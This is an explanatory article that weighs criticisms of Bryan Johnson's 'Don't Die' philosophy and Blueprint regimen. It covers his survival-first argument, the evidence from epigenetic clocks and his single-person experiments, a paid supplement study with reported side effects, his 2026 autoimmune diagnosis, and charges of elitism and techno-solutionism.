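# Criticisms of Bryan Johnson's "Don't Die" philosophy and his replies

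## What does Bryan Johnson claim?

Bryan Johnson is an American technology entrepreneur who became famous in 2023 for spending about $2 million a year trying to slow his own ageing. He also founded Don't Die, a moral philosophy and movement whose central tenet is that existence is the highest virtue for individuals, for humanity and for artificial intelligence. He presents it as preparation for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Critics of the health project and the philosophy include longevity scientists who doubt his evidence and writers who find the whole enterprise selfish or elitist. His claims have changed over the years, so critics writing in 2024 and in 2026 were not always responding to the same ones.

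Johnson founded Braintree, an online and mobile payments company, in 2007, and PayPal bought it for $800 million in 2013, Fortune reported in 2023. TechSpot's *Longevity-obsessed millionaire Bryan Johnson wonders whether his bid to live forever* (2026) reports that he earned more than $300 million from the sale. He later founded Kernel, a brain-technology company. He has worked on brain-computer interfaces, devices that link a brain to a machine, according to the host of Core Memory's podcast episode *Life Beyond Blueprint* (2025).

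Johnson says his start-up years left him worn out and deeply depressed, working among founders who bragged about sleeping three or four hours a night. He began Blueprint in 2021 as a remedy. A team of doctors measures his organs, compares the results with published research and writes a protocol for food, sleep, exercise and pills, which Johnson follows without making any decisions himself. Friends asked for the same products, then friends of friends, and Blueprint became a company that sells supplements, protein powder and olive oil. In July 2025 he announced that he would hire a chief executive and a chief technology officer to run it. Pringle (2025), in *Bryan Johnson is hiring a CEO for his company, Blueprint*, reported that the business was keeping him from the one question that consumed him, how the human race survives superintelligence. In his view, dealing with a supplier's faulty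 shipment took time away from making Don't Die "the fastest-growing ideology in history".

Johnson proposes Don't Die as, among other things, an alignment target for AI. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend it to have, and the alignment target is the goal or set of values with which developers mean to align the system.

### Existence as the highest virtue

Johnson gave a long statement of the philosophy in November 2025 on a cryptocurrency podcast, in the episode Bankless' *Bryan Johnson* (2025). Existence itself is the highest virtue, he said, ahead of profit, status and power. When one of the hosts asked whose existence he meant, the individual's or humanity's, he answered that he meant both. He then named four principles:

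- don't die individually;
- don't kill each other;
- don't destroy the planet;
- align AI with Don't Die.

He had been reciting a version of this list for at least two years, with only the last item different. In July 2023, Thompson Payton recorded that item as "Don't underestimate aligning with AI" (*Bryan Johnson, the tech CEO spending millions to be 18 again*), which leaves it unclear whether people should adapt to AI or the reverse. By 2025, Johnson was clearly saying that AI should take on a human commitment to survival.

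Johnson suggests that people set an example for AI by practising Don't Die themselves, which means not killing themselves or one another. He also argues that a machine might come to share the goal unprompted. In his view, any being that becomes superintelligent has only one enemy left, entropy, the tendency of ordered things to run down. It would first secure its own survival and only then consider what to do with its existence. Since he regards ageing as entropy in the human body, he sees people and machines as engaged in the same struggle.

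In *I Dined with Bryan Johnson and Didn't Die*, an interviewer for the longevity site Lifespan.io told Johnson that "exercise, eat healthy, sleep well" seemed an anticlimactic answer to the age of AI. Johnson replied that most people feel powerless before climate change, nuclear weapons and AI, but that they can act on their own bodies. He said that someone who starts to eat well begins to notice what the school is feeding their child, and then how society treats the planet. He calls the present order a "die culture" and says that a person who skips sleep and exercise endorses it. Religion Watch's *On/File* noted that he has also begun organising the movement as a religion.

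Johnson also argues from history. He told Bankless that capitalism set out to solve scarcity and did, but produced compulsion, and that democracy promised free choice, but its citizens are now slaves to their addictions. He thinks there is room for a new moral philosophy when old systems start to undermine their own purposes and a technology like AI arrives in the same period. He imagines people in 2500 looking back on the late 2020s and early 2030s as the time when humans worked out that existence comes first.

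### The argument, step by step

The interview lasts more than an hour and wanders a good deal. Put in order, the case for Don't Die runs as follows.

1. Death may no longer be inevitable.
2. People now trade life, their own and other people's, for wealth, status and power.
3. Nobody wants to die right now.
4. We understand a future with superintelligence as poorly as *Homo erectus* understood ours.
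5. So the one sensible commitment is to survive.

Johnson argues that his philosophy is timely because new technology may mean that death is no longer inevitable. While everyone was certain to die, he says, any moral framework would do, and people spent thousands of years "shipping product" to help one another cope, including heaven, reincarnation, legacy and children. He regards all of these as earlier versions of Don't Die. When Weiss pressed him for evidence in *How Not to Die in 2025*, he said that science already has the basic tools to slow ageing substantially and regenerate organs, though not yet as clinical therapies, and conceded that one has to squint to see it.

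Johnson says people trade their lives for money, citing cryptocurrency traders he knows who wake every couple of hours to check prices and exhaust themselves. He says companies similarly accept environmental damage for the sake of growth. He says he does not oppose capitalism or democracy as such, but he objects that wealth, status and power have become ends in themselves, for which people will sacrifice anything.

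Johnson claims that no one wants to die right now. He does not claim that everyone wants to live for ever, and he knows that many people, when asked, say they would be bored. But he argues that wanting to live for tomorrow amounts to wanting to live for ever, because tomorrow always holds something interesting. His favourite evidence is the first month of the COVID pandemic, when people around the world cancelled their plans almost at once. He expects AI to bring a comparable shock, perhaps a "Chernobyl moment", after which society will split between those who choose Don't Die and those who don't.

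Johnson relies most on a comparison with *Homo erectus*, a human ancestor of about a million years ago. If asked about the future of the species, *Homo erectus* would have predicted more foraging and more war. It could not have mentioned atoms, radio waves or antibiotics, because it had no concepts for them. Johnson thinks our forecasts about AI, hopeful or gloomy, are limited in the same way. He still held this view in October 2026, when Mills (2026), in *This "Don't Die" guy has his limits for AI*, asked him about the danger of extinction. He answered that no human knows enough to say whether utopia, dystopia or extinction lies ahead.

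In the Weiss interview, early in 2025, he had used the same comparison differently. Weiss raised the complaint that a man so busy avoiding death misses the things that make life worth living. Johnson replied that *Homo erectus* could not have told us what a beautiful life is, and that we are "equally as primitive". Here he claims that we don't know what is worth wanting, as well as what will happen. His conclusion depends on this much stronger claim. If we cannot trust our present ideas of a good life, then we cannot rely on profit, status or most other goals, and what remains is the wish not to die, which he believes everyone shares. Survival also lets us keep asking the other questions. He calls survival the "zero order priority" and describes the whole position as intellectual humility.

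### Biology as the next sandbox

Johnson's idea of survival involves changing what we are. His picture of the future belongs to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. Gasda (2026), who has written a play about a fictional transhumanist, calls Johnson transhumanism's most famous avatar.

Johnson told Bankless that people first learned to arrange atoms, which let them build houses, bridges and aeroplanes. Then they learned to arrange zeros and ones and built software. He calls the genetic code the next "sandbox" and expects people to play in it as freely as they did in the others, altering their bodies and eventually their conscious experience. He has already travelled to Honduras for a gene therapy that raises follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. In December 2025 he said that he was having thousands of miniature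 copies of his organs grown in dishes, so that he could test drugs on them before taking the drugs himself.

Johnson uses AI to make sense of data about his body. He says he has collected 4.2 billion data points in five years, more than any human could master. But he told Mills he would "never trust my health to an AI" because current systems are both brilliant and dumb. He is also training AI agents (programs that can act on a person's behalf) on his brain and personality. If his body failed, he would consider continuing in another form, perhaps as one of these agents, though he told Mills he would much rather stay as he is.

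Beyond this, Johnson declines to describe what the future would be like. When the Bankless hosts asked him to sketch a life of 500 years, he returned to the example of *Homo erectus* and said he had no idea. Earlier in the interview, a host worried that people might lose their humanity by fusing with AI, and Johnson proposed a thought experiment about an existence with nowhere to go, nothing to do and no one to become. When one host said it felt like jail, Johnson agreed. He thinks the discomfort shows how tightly people hold to their current idea of what existence is for, and he recommends trying the thought experiment for a month.

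### From "not immortality" to Immortals

Johnson has said different things at different times about whether he means to live for ever. In February 2024 his stated goal was to make death optional (Pringle, 2024, *Bryan Johnson, the tech founder spending millions to be 18 again*). In another article the same week, he insisted that his own death did not matter so long as the species cared only about not dying (Pringle, 2024, *Biohacking millionaire Bryan Johnson welcomes the ‘haters’ like Elon Musk*). A year later Weiss asked whether he thought he was going to die, and he said no, adding that "forever" is not something a human mind can contemplate. Yet in his book *Zeroism*, which Stewart (2025) reviews unsympathetically in *Bryan Johnson vs the death defenders*, Johnson writes, "I have never said that I am pursuing immortality." In November 2025 he twice told Bankless that Don't Die was not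 a pursuit of immortality, and called it a team sport that nobody could win alone.

About a month after this disavowal, in December 2025, Johnson announced that he wanted to make humans immortal by 2039, which he considered a "reasonable target" (Royle, 2025, *Tech CEO Bryan Johnson says he'll make humans immortal by 2039*). He pointed to new therapies that might reverse ageing by decades once researchers had fixed "buggy" side effects such as cancer. He also cited jellyfish and lobsters, whose biology scientists link to slow ageing and whose "software" he wants to port to humans. He counted on AI to speed up the research, but admitted that his team did not know how it would reach the goal.

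In June 2026 Johnson renamed his company Immortals and wrote that some people will live for ever. He meant that life expectancy would rise faster than people age, a condition that longevity enthusiasts call escape velocity. For example, someone who can expect 40 more years would normally have 39 left a year later, but if medicine added 1.1 years in that time, they would have 40.1. If this happened every year, their remaining life expectancy would keep growing. "Immortal" here describes this trend in medicine, and a person could still die in, for example, a car crash.

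Even so, the emphasis had changed. Johnson had said in November that Don't Die was "entirely for everybody", but his June prediction was about some people. By October Mills (2026), in *Inside Bryan Johnson's quest to make 300 the new 70*, described two businesses, Blueprint for consumer products and Immortals for private longevity care at up to $1 million a year. Between June and October, weeks after the renaming and shortly after disclosing an autoimmune disease, Johnson posted that he wondered whether he had taken "this whole longevity thing too far". If that was a retreat, it was brief, since Mills found him in October still planning to live for ever.

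### How he answers critics

Johnson says that he welcomes criticism. "I love the haters," he told Pringle in 2024, because they were at least not apathetic and were trying, like everyone, to make sense of being human. He sometimes concedes a point with good humour. When Mills asked which longevity treatments were snake oil, he said basically everything on social media. She pointed out that this included him, and he agreed that most things do not work. His humour can also be sharp. In October 2026 he posted that an AI agent was logging every negative comment about him and would email the critics' wider social circles the next morning, then said that he was joking. Wilkins (2026), in *Bryan Johnson Announces Plans for Mass Revenge*, did not find it funny.

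Johnson is less genial in *Zeroism*, where, according to Stewart, he complains of a "tsunami of hate" and calls people who doubt that death can be escaped "helpless" and "death defenders". By October 2026 he seemed to think the burden of proof lay entirely with the doubters. "Why do I need to defend that life is good?" he asked in an interview with Cleave (2026, *‘Biohacker’ Bryan Johnson*). In the same interview he placed himself in the lineage of Jesus, the Buddha and Muhammad.

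In his more considered reply to moral objections, Johnson explains where he thinks they come from. In 2023 Fortune's editor-in-chief asked whether he had gone too far in taking blood plasma from his teenage son. Johnson answered that people label some things normal and others crazy, that what is normal today seemed crazy to an earlier generation, and that "every generation falls for the same trap". He expanded on this on Bankless, after a host said that wanting not to die felt selfish to him. Johnson gave the example of feeling obliged to return a compliment. He said such rules are scripts that people learn so early that they mistake them for truths, though they are not true in the way that physics or mathematics is. He suspected that the host's unease was also a script.

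When Weiss told Johnson that some longevity researchers call his claim to be doing science bogus, Johnson replied, "They don't understand what I'm trying to do." He said he was trying to solve for human existence, not to get a paper into *Nature*. Earlier in the same conversation, though, he had described his treatments as a "scientific, evidence-based approach" to making his organs younger.

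## Does the evidence support his health claims?

Most of the evidence Johnson offers for his treatments is data from his own body. His best-known results are estimates of biological age, meaning how aged a body is based on measurements rather than date of birth. They come from epigenetic clocks, formulas that estimate age or pace of ageing from chemical marks on DNA.

### How an epigenetic clock works

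The marks are methyl groups, small clusters of atoms that attach to DNA at particular sites and help switch genes on and off. A laboratory measures the share of DNA copies in a blood sample that carry the mark at each of several hundred thousand sites. Some sites gain marks as people get older and others lose them. To build a clock, researchers collect samples from many people of known age and run a regression that picks out the most informative sites and gives each one a weight. To estimate a new person's age, they multiply the reading at each of these sites by its weight and add up the results.

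The meaning of a clock's result depends on what researchers trained its formula to predict. The oldest clocks, Horvath's and Hannum's, predict calendar age, so a 48-year-old man who scores 43 has DNA marks typical of someone aged 43. Later clocks predict the risk of illness or death. DunedinPACE, the source of Johnson's favourite number, predicts how fast a body is deteriorating.

*DunedinPACE, a DNA methylation biomarker of the pace of aging* (Belsky, Caspi and colleagues, 2022) drew on a long-running study of 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Researchers had examined members of the group at ages 26, 32, 38 and 45. *Biological Aging Acceleration Due to Environmental Exposures* reports that they tracked 19 measures of the heart, kidneys, liver, lungs, teeth and other systems. They used the changes to calculate how quickly each person was declining, then looked for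 a pattern of DNA marks that matched this rate and settled on 173 sites. One blood test can therefore roughly estimate what took two decades of check-ups to measure. A score of 1 is the average pace, one year of biological ageing per calendar year.

### What a pace of 0.76 means

Johnson has reported a score of 0.76, which means about 277 days of ageing a year. That is 88 days less than a calendar year, which is why he jokes that he gets the last three months free. If he kept that score, he would age about three years for every four that passed.

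This does not show that he will live longer. The score means only that the marks in Johnson's blood resemble those of Dunedin members who declined slowly between 26 and 45. None of those people had reached old age, so the data behind the formula don't show how anyone fares at 80. In other groups, low scores are associated with less illness and fewer deaths. But a person who lowers the score with pills might change the marks without changing whatever kept the slow agers healthy.

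Researchers hope to use clocks like this as surrogate endpoints, which are quick stand-ins for outcomes that take decades to appear. *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans*, which introduced an earlier version of DunedinPACE, gives this as the reason for building such a clock. Validating a clock for this use would require trials in which a treatment lowers people's scores and those people then live or stay well longer. Nobody has yet shown this for human lifespan.

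Recent work on using epigenetic clocks to measure a treatment's effects is moderately encouraging. *Biological Versus Technical Reliability of Epigenetic Clocks and Implications for Disease Prognosis* describes a test in which researchers resampled repeat measurements a thousand times. With the less reliable clocks, including Horvath's and Hannum's, the apparent link with later mental ability ranged from highly significant to not significant, depending on which measurements were used. DunedinPACE, the clock Johnson uses, was among the steadiest, so he has at least chosen a good measure.

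Clocks also respond to treatments, but only slightly on average. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* covers 51 interventions and 16 clocks. The average effect size was a fall of 0.06, compared with a rise of 0.14 after events that speed up ageing. This is a reason to be careful with any dramatic drop in one person's clock results.

### Five years younger, or ten years older

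In the Netflix documentary about him, released in January 2025, Johnson said that his regimen had "reversed my biological age 5.1 years". The figure is an average of several clocks. *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* defends averaging as a simple way to detect a real shift. With so many clocks to choose from, a researcher could otherwise report whichever one showed the desired result. The paper sets three conditions for believing a result: the most reliable clocks should respond, clocks trained on mortality or pace of ageing should also respond, and several clocks should move in the same direction.

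We can't tell from an average alone whether Johnson's result met those conditions. If two clocks fall by 12 years each and two others rise by 2 years each, the average falls by 5 years, even though the person has aged according to half the clocks. To judge the claim, a reader would need the separate readings and some idea of how much they vary while the regimen stays the same.

The New York Times reported in March 2025 that some test results showed Johnson's biological age had risen by as much as 10 years. The newspaper had seen charts of blood tests from internal studies of his health between January 2022 and February 2024. Former employees and others told it that he sometimes chose the most favorable results. Johnson replied that the film's production team had chosen the 5.1 figure, which came from an experiment in early 2023, and that "biological age measurements fluctuate" with the test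 and other factors.

Johnson's point about fluctuation is fair. "As much as 10 years" is the worst reading in a range, and it is no better a guide to his true condition than the best one. But if his readings can move that far for reasons unrelated to ageing, the 5.1-year fall reported in the film may also be fluctuation, and he can't dismiss the bad results as noise while keeping the good one. The producers may have chosen the number, but Johnson said it on camera.

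Even a very precise clock could mislead a person who organises his life around it. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Schools that teach to the test can raise scores without pupils learning more. Johnson said in the film that one of Blueprint's key objectives was "the lowest possible biological age". If he tried new pills and kept only those followed by a better score, he would end up with some that made him healthier, some that only changed the marks the clock measures and some that he happened to start before a lucky reading. After a few dozen rounds his scores would look excellent whichever kind was most common.

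The best defence against this objection is that Johnson tracks many measurements, organ by organ, rather than just one. If a treatment improved one test result while harming him, the harm would probably show up in another. This seems to have happened with rapamycin.

### Experiments on one man

Rapamycin suppresses the immune system, and doctors use it mainly to stop transplant patients from rejecting a new organ. It also extends the lives of mice by 23% to 60%, according to a June 2026 *Nature* article reprinted in *Scientific American* as *Silicon Valley's longevity biohackers are engaged in a dangerous experiment*. The evidence in people is much more limited. In a 2014 study, a related drug improved the response to flu vaccination in more than 200 people aged 65 and over, and a follow-up in 2018 found fewer respiratory infections. In a 2023 survey, 333 people who took rapamycin without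 a standard medical reason generally said they felt better for it, but the survey may have missed those who felt worse and stopped.

Johnson began taking rapamycin in 2019 and tried several doses and schedules. He stopped in September 2024 after skin infections, high blood glucose, abnormal blood fats and a raised resting heart rate. His team found no other cause, and changing the dose had not helped. FoundMyFitness' *Long-term use of rapamycin in humans may not outweigh potential drawbacks* adds the concern that the drug might speed up markers of ageing. To his credit, Johnson published all this himself, even though the drug had been part of his programme for about five years.

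An experiment on a single person, called an N-of-1 experiment, can test for side effects fairly well. They can appear within weeks and fade when the person stops taking the drug, and a careful experimenter can alternate the drug with a placebo to check. But this method can't show whether Johnson's regimen lengthens his life, because nobody will know when he would have died without it. He also changes many things at once. The film showed him taking 54 pills a day, and by October 2026 Mills put the number at 30. If a marker improves, he can't easily tell which pill caused it, or whether any did.

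The researchers who spoke to *Nature* mostly objected on these grounds. Andrew Steele, an independent longevity researcher, said that no medical intervention has been proven to extend human life by targeting ageing itself. Nir Barzilai, a geneticist at Albert Einstein College of Medicine, was less critical. He said that Johnson's choices make sense and are "based on biology but not on clinical evidence", but also that "Science is not on n = 1". Matt Kaeberlein, who studies the biology of ageing, thinks the data on such treatments contain some signal and "a whole lot of noise", and that the public can't tell them apart. David Gems of University College London attributed the whole trend to "hubris from tech-bro people" who assume that success in business will carry over to ageing.

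Gems was describing arrogance, and an arrogant experimenter can still get a correct result. The objections from Steele and Barzilai are harder to answer. Johnson's team replied that randomised controlled trials remain the gold standard for a single therapy, but said "we regard n-of-1 measurement as the next frontier". One person can be measured in far more detail than a trial could afford for thousands, and the team says it has already made observations never made in a human before.

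That is a reasonable case for n-of-1 work as a source of ideas, since a surprising reading in Johnson's body could well give researchers something to test. But his results don't show whether a product will work for other people, and customers do assume it will. Faye Mythen, who runs a longevity clinic in London, said that clients ask for "the Blueprint" by name before anyone has taken any measurements.

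Steele estimates that a proper trial of rapamycin in healthy adults would cost $50 million to $100 million, which is 25 to 50 times what Johnson reportedly spends on his health each year. The wealthy people who follow the same fashions could fund it together, but Steele says he hasn't worked out how to turn their enthusiasm into "actual science".

Johnson's blood plasma experiment had a similar outcome, but accounts of it conflict. In 2023 he received plasma from his son, then 17, in an exchange that also involved his own father. The US Food and Drug Administration warned against young-plasma infusions in 2019 and again in 2024. The article in Scientific American says that Johnson still uses them regularly, but his own statements suggest otherwise. *Tech CEO Bryan Johnson admits he saw ‘no benefits’* (Mikhail, 2023) reported his conclusion in July 2023. In October 2026 he told Mills that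 the plasma had not helped him but had helped his father, a claim that again rests on one person's result.

### The Blueprint product study

In early 2024, Blueprint tried to test its supplements on people other than Johnson. It recruited customers to take them for 90 days, with tests before and after. According to documents seen by the New York Times, about 1,700 people took part. Each paid more than $2,100, or over $3.5 million in total. Some executives, including Oliver Zolman, Johnson's longevity doctor, had wanted to follow standard clinical procedure and choose participants at random. Johnson instead had customers pay to take part, and later told the newspaper that studies based on self-experimentation typically don't cover participants' costs.

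About 60% of participants had at least one side effect, according to the documents. Employees recorded complaints of nausea, bloating, vomiting and heartburn. Blood tests also showed that some participants' testosterone fell and that some became prediabetic, though the newspaper could not establish how severe the effects were. Zolman left that summer after raising concerns about the results, according to people familiar with his departure, although Johnson gave a different reason. Johnson had promised to publish the results by the summer of 2024. In January 2025 he released favourable data for about 300 people, fewer than one in five participants.

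Johnson told the newspaper that these were "common side effects with any food, beverage or supplement". He answered the concern about testosterone and blood sugar only in general terms, saying that the study's metrics had moved into the normal range or stayed there. That could be true even if testosterone fell, because the normal range is wide enough for a man's level to drop considerably and still be within it. A group average can also stay normal while some participants fall outside the range. He could settle the matter by publishing each participant's readings without names.

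J. Paul Neeley, a designer who had tracked his own health for years and admired Johnson, described taking part in the study in Coda Story. At first he felt wonderful, bounded up stairs and did extra pull-ups. Then his ears began to ring and he started waking in the small hours, unable to switch off his mind, and within a few weeks he gave up the supplements. He says that Johnson praised good experiences in the participants' chat group, while people who reported bad ones were told to wait for the statistics. The organisers removed Neeley from the group at one point for "fear mongering". By his account, they also changed the products partway through and opened sales to a further group before the study had finished, and he concluded that he had joined a product launch.

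Johnson replied to Coda Story that he takes all feedback seriously and that the participants had received the results. Neeley's complaint is that they never received the full data. Johnson also listed improvements over the 90 days, all of them, he said, statistically significant:

- symptoms of depression, 23%;
- symptoms of anxiety, 26%;
- blood pressure, 7%;
- sleep quality, 3.9%;
- kidney dysfunction, normalised for 25.6%.

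The study had no control group of similar people who took a placebo or nothing, so it can't show that the supplements caused the changes it found in participants. People who have spent $2,100 to feel better may well report that they do, which matters most for the mood and sleep results. People who join a health study also often start eating and sleeping more carefully, although Blueprint encouraged participants to keep to their usual routines. Kidney readings vary from one test to the next, so some people who fall just outside the normal range will be back inside it three months later without treatment. A fair count would also include people who moved out of the normal range.

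The same caution applies to the harms. Some people who take a placebo for three months will also report headaches or bloating, so the 60% doesn't measure how many people the supplements hurt, and Neeley can't be sure what made his ears ring. But while a company needs good evidence before it advertises a benefit, a cluster of complaints is reason enough to investigate a possible harm and tell customers about it. If Neeley's account is right, Blueprint largely failed to meet either standard.

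### Sleep, exercise and diet

The ordinary parts of the regimen have much better support. Decades of research on very large numbers of people link regular exercise, enough sleep and a good diet with less disease and longer life. Johnson recommends these first, and the Lifespan Research Institute profile of him names caloric restriction and good sleep as probably the most effective parts of Blueprint. In Northeastern Global News' *What Bryan Johnson’s diagnosis says about the limits of health tracking*, the data scientist Ram Hariharan says that most insights from biomarkers point back to the same few habits, along with managing stress and avoiding tobacco and alcohol.

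Even for sleep, some of the more specific claims remain uncertain. *Poor sleep is robustly correlated with accelerated aging* describes the evidence for causation as mixed in its full title. People who are ageing badly may sleep badly as a result. This makes it hard to estimate how many days a good night's sleep saves, though it is no reason to sleep less.

The benefits of the basics also make it harder to judge everything else Johnson does. He came to Blueprint overweight, stressed and short of sleep, and has since lost more than 50 pounds. Anyone who made that change would expect better blood pressure, blood sugar and mood. His good condition now is roughly what we would expect from following the free advice, so we can learn little from it about the pills.

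### The 2026 diagnosis

On June 30, 2026, Johnson disclosed that he had autoimmune gastritis, in which the immune system attacks the stomach's acid-making cells. The disease reduces vitamin B12 absorption, thins the stomach lining over the years, and raises the risk of stomach cancer. It has no cure, but doctors can manage it. Johnson's team had noticed that he was short of iron without being anaemic. *Bryan Johnson Spent Tens of Millions Trying Not to Die* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a colonoscopy then ruled out cancer and hidden blood loss, before an endoscopy and biopsies confirmed the disease at an early stage.

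Critics asked whether his regimen had failed or had even made him ill. Johnson replied that his autoimmune gastritis began more than 20 years ago and that without his recent care "it would be a lot worse". The early onset is plausible. Ingrid Yang, a physician writing in Outside, points out that doctors diagnosed him with autoimmune thyroid disease at 21, and that the two diseases often occur together. In one study of 319 people with autoimmune gastritis, slightly more than half also had a thyroid disorder, and about three-quarters of those disorders were autoimmune. Because of this link, Yang doubts his suggestion that childhood sugar and a stressful decade were to blame. His claim about his recent care can't be tested, because no one can know how the disease would have progressed without it. Yang thinks the regimen may or may not have changed the course of the disease.

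The diagnosis doesn't refute Blueprint. Healthy people also develop autoimmune diseases, and one man's illness is weak evidence, as are his good skin and his low score on an aging clock. The diagnosis does bear on the narrower claim that intensive measurement catches health problems early. Hariharan calls Johnson "arguably the most measured human alive" and notes that the disease still went undetected for years. Johnson seems to agree in part. The Standard's *Biohacker Bryan Johnson reveals incurable stomach disease that eats itself* reports that he described his low iron stores, which his tests had shown, as an early warning he had missed. But many people with this disease have no symptoms and no reason to get tested, and his testing did eventually find it before it had gone far.

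A month later, on July 30, he posted that he wondered whether he had taken longevity too far. Dazed read this as a change of heart brought on by the illness, but he gives no reason in the post as TechSpot quotes it. Around the same time, on a trip to Australia, he ate animal protein for the first time in six years and called it an experiment. Outlook Business reports that he then described a sharp fall in his fibre-digesting gut bacteria and a rise in bile-tolerant ones, adding that this applied only to his own body. He seems, then, to be still measuring himself. Neither his doubt nor his usual confidence is evidence of whether the regimen works.

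By October he had an argument for continuing Blueprint that depended far less on its effectiveness than the claims in the film did. He told Mills that even if the routine doesn't meaningfully change his lifespan, another 30 years might be long enough for AI to cure his disease and slow or reverse his ageing. An American man of 49 can already expect to live about 30 more years, so Johnson mainly needs to avoid dying early, and the best-supported ways to do that are ordinary health measures.

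## Is the project techno-solutionist, elitist or part of TESCREAL?

Some objections to Johnson's project don't depend on whether his health claims are true. Some writers call the project techno-solutionist. Others say that it serves the rich, or place it in TESCREAL, a family of ideologies that some scholars trace back to eugenics. Critics often make these charges together, but each could be true without the others. Johnson could be treating moral questions as engineering problems even if he sold everything at cost, and charging a million dollars a year wouldn't mean that he shared an ideology with anyone.

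### Means without ends

Techno-solutionism is the habit of treating social or moral problems as technical ones that a product or algorithm can solve. Vinokour (2025) spent a day at Johnson's Don't Die Summit in New York for The Nation and accuses him of it in *Vampire Weekend*. She teaches Russian and Slavic studies at New York University and takes her main idea from Max Horkheimer, a philosopher of the Frankfurt School of social theory.

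In the 1940s, Horkheimer criticised "instrumental rationality", in which people look for the most efficient means to an end without examining the end itself. A railway clerk reasons this way when planning the fastest route for a train without asking who is on it or what awaits them. In Vinokour's account, the Frankfurt School's central example was the Holocaust, in which many small decisions that seemed sensible and neutral added up to something monstrous.

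She thinks Johnson pursues long life in the same spirit. Speakers at the summit explained how to raise one's VO2max, the most oxygen a body can use during hard exercise, but not what the extra years would be for. She also calls the project recursive, because Johnson puts enormous effort into becoming healthier and then uses the health he gains for more of the same effort.

This describes the summit fairly, but not the Don't Die philosophy. Johnson does make an argument about ends, whether or not it works. He says that people today can't judge what a good life is, so they should survive until they can. Vinokour's point holds in a narrower form. Johnson postpones the question of what life is for, but meanwhile his regimen fills much of each day, which is one way of answering it.

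Vinokour also complains that Johnson offers private purchases as answers to public problems. He told his audience to remove microplastics from their water with filters that cost "just 200 or 300 bucks on Amazon". Such filters protect only the households that buy them, and she heard nothing about why the plastic is there or how to stop it at the source.

Another scheme announced that day, Don't Die Certified, fits the charge less well. Members of the public would each give $100 towards a laboratory test of a food product, which would go ahead once donations reached $1,000. The organisers would post the results on social media and invite the manufacturer to cover the cost, and each donor would get back $110. Vinokour asks why a company would agree to this, and Johnson didn't explain. A company with a clean result might pay for the publicity, but one with a bad result would have good reason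 to ignore the invitation. Still, published results would help anyone who shops for food, and campaigners could use them to press for regulation.

Johnson names public problems, including what schools feed children, but the remedies he promoted at the summit were mostly things to buy or crowdfund. Stewart, a writer and public health worker, proposes other ways to extend human life: climate policy, free health care and schooling, good jobs, income redistribution and an end to wars, none of which an entrepreneur can sell.

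### The algorithm and the tired mind

One slide at the summit read "Never let your mind decide". Johnson bases this advice on ordinary lapses in self-control. His lead doctor, Mike Mallin, admitted to the audience that after a tiring work trip he had bought a bag of cheese crackers and eaten half of it at once. Johnson advises making such decisions ahead of time, so that nobody has to make them when exhausted. His name for the part of the mind that gives in is the "rascal self". Stewart reports that Johnson once decided to "fire" Evening Bryan, the version of himself who ate brownies under stress.

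People have long used this method without computers, for example by keeping no wine in the house when they want to drink less. Johnson's "algorithm" also seems to have involved little computing originally. Michelle Santiago Cortés points out in ArtReview's *The Tech Bro Longevity Complex* that in the Netflix film the word refers to a set of practices chosen by Johnson and about 30 doctors and consultants. She thinks he borrows the language of computing to make their choices look objective. If she is right, a Blueprint customer is following the advice of a group of people rather than a machine, without hearing where those people disagreed.

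Johnson has since described something closer to real automation. In November 2025 he told Bankless that he gives his measurements to AI and follows the protocol it returns. He said he wanted to automate the whole process for customers too, but "we're not there yet". Yet in October 2026 he told Mills that he would never trust his health to an AI.

We can partly reconcile these statements. On the most charitable reading, AI looks for patterns, doctors decide what to do about them, and Johnson follows the doctors' plan without reconsidering it every evening. It is consistent for him to distrust both his own impulses and unsupervised AI. He distrusts AI because current systems still make stupid mistakes, so "never" may apply only until they improve.

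But Johnson also told Mills that his data have "exceeded the capacity for a human to understand". If so, his doctors can't fully check how the AI reached a conclusion. They can still try what it suggests and measure the result, but then they face all the problems of experimenting on one man. Their supervision therefore protects Johnson less as he relies more on patterns that no human can see.

Emmett Short, who hosts a news show for Lifespan.io and calls Johnson's self-experiments commendable, objects even to an algorithm that makes no mistakes. If your favourite ice cream is chocolate and the algorithm finds that vanilla is better for you, Johnson, as Short understands him, would have you learn to prefer vanilla. Short would rather have someone make healthier chocolate ice cream, because he thinks technology should adapt to what people want. Johnson could reply that many of our wants come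 from companies that profit from them, which is a fair point about junk food but a weaker one about an evening with friends. One man at the summit told Vinokour that because of the regimen he misses out on beers with friends and late-night pizza with roommates. But Johnson told Bankless that friendships and good relationships are among the most valuable therapies, so a good algorithm might recommend having pizza with roommates.

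### What it costs

Early buyers could attend the New York summit for $249. An acupuncturist who paid about $700 for a Premium ticket told Vinokour that nothing about it was premium. The most expensive ticket cost $1,799 and came with a gift bag and an unspecified "Exclusive Don't Die Experience" with Johnson.

In February 2026 Johnson launched his Immortals coaching programme, with three places at $1 million a year. Clients would get his exact protocol, a dedicated team, extensive testing and round-the-clock access to an AI called BryanAI. In *For $1M, you can pay Bryan Johnson (or BryanAI?) to teach you*, Silberling (2026) compared this with two other longevity companies aimed at the wealthy, whose top programmes cost $15,000 and $21,500 a year. Johnson also offered a "supported tier" at $60,000. According to Axios (2026), he said that more than 1,500 people applied in the first 30 hours.

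Johnson replies to the charge of elitism that he publishes his protocol for free and that Don't Die is a collective effort. In his launch post for Immortals, he says the long-term goal is universal access, "regardless of income or willpower", and that costs will fall as the systems grow.

Johnson's free publication of his regimen is a real answer to the charge of elitism, because the parts with the best evidence, such as sleep and exercise, cost little. Stewart still calls it thin altruism, since only people who can rearrange their whole day around their health can use most of the advice. A nurse on night shifts, for example, can't go to bed at 8:30 as Johnson does.

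At the start of 2024, Johnson posted that he would make "history's most nutritious program" cost-competitive with fast food and sell it worldwide (Pringle, 2024, *Multimillionaire biohacker Bryan Johnson swipes back at Elon Musk's criticism*). A year later, Blueprint's fresh meals cost $15 to $20 a plate. That is more than most fast-food meals, and Vinokour compared hers unfavourably with the health bowls that mid-priced chains sell. So by early 2025 he had not met the target, at least for prepared meals. People can prepare his vegetables and nuts at home for much less if they have the time.

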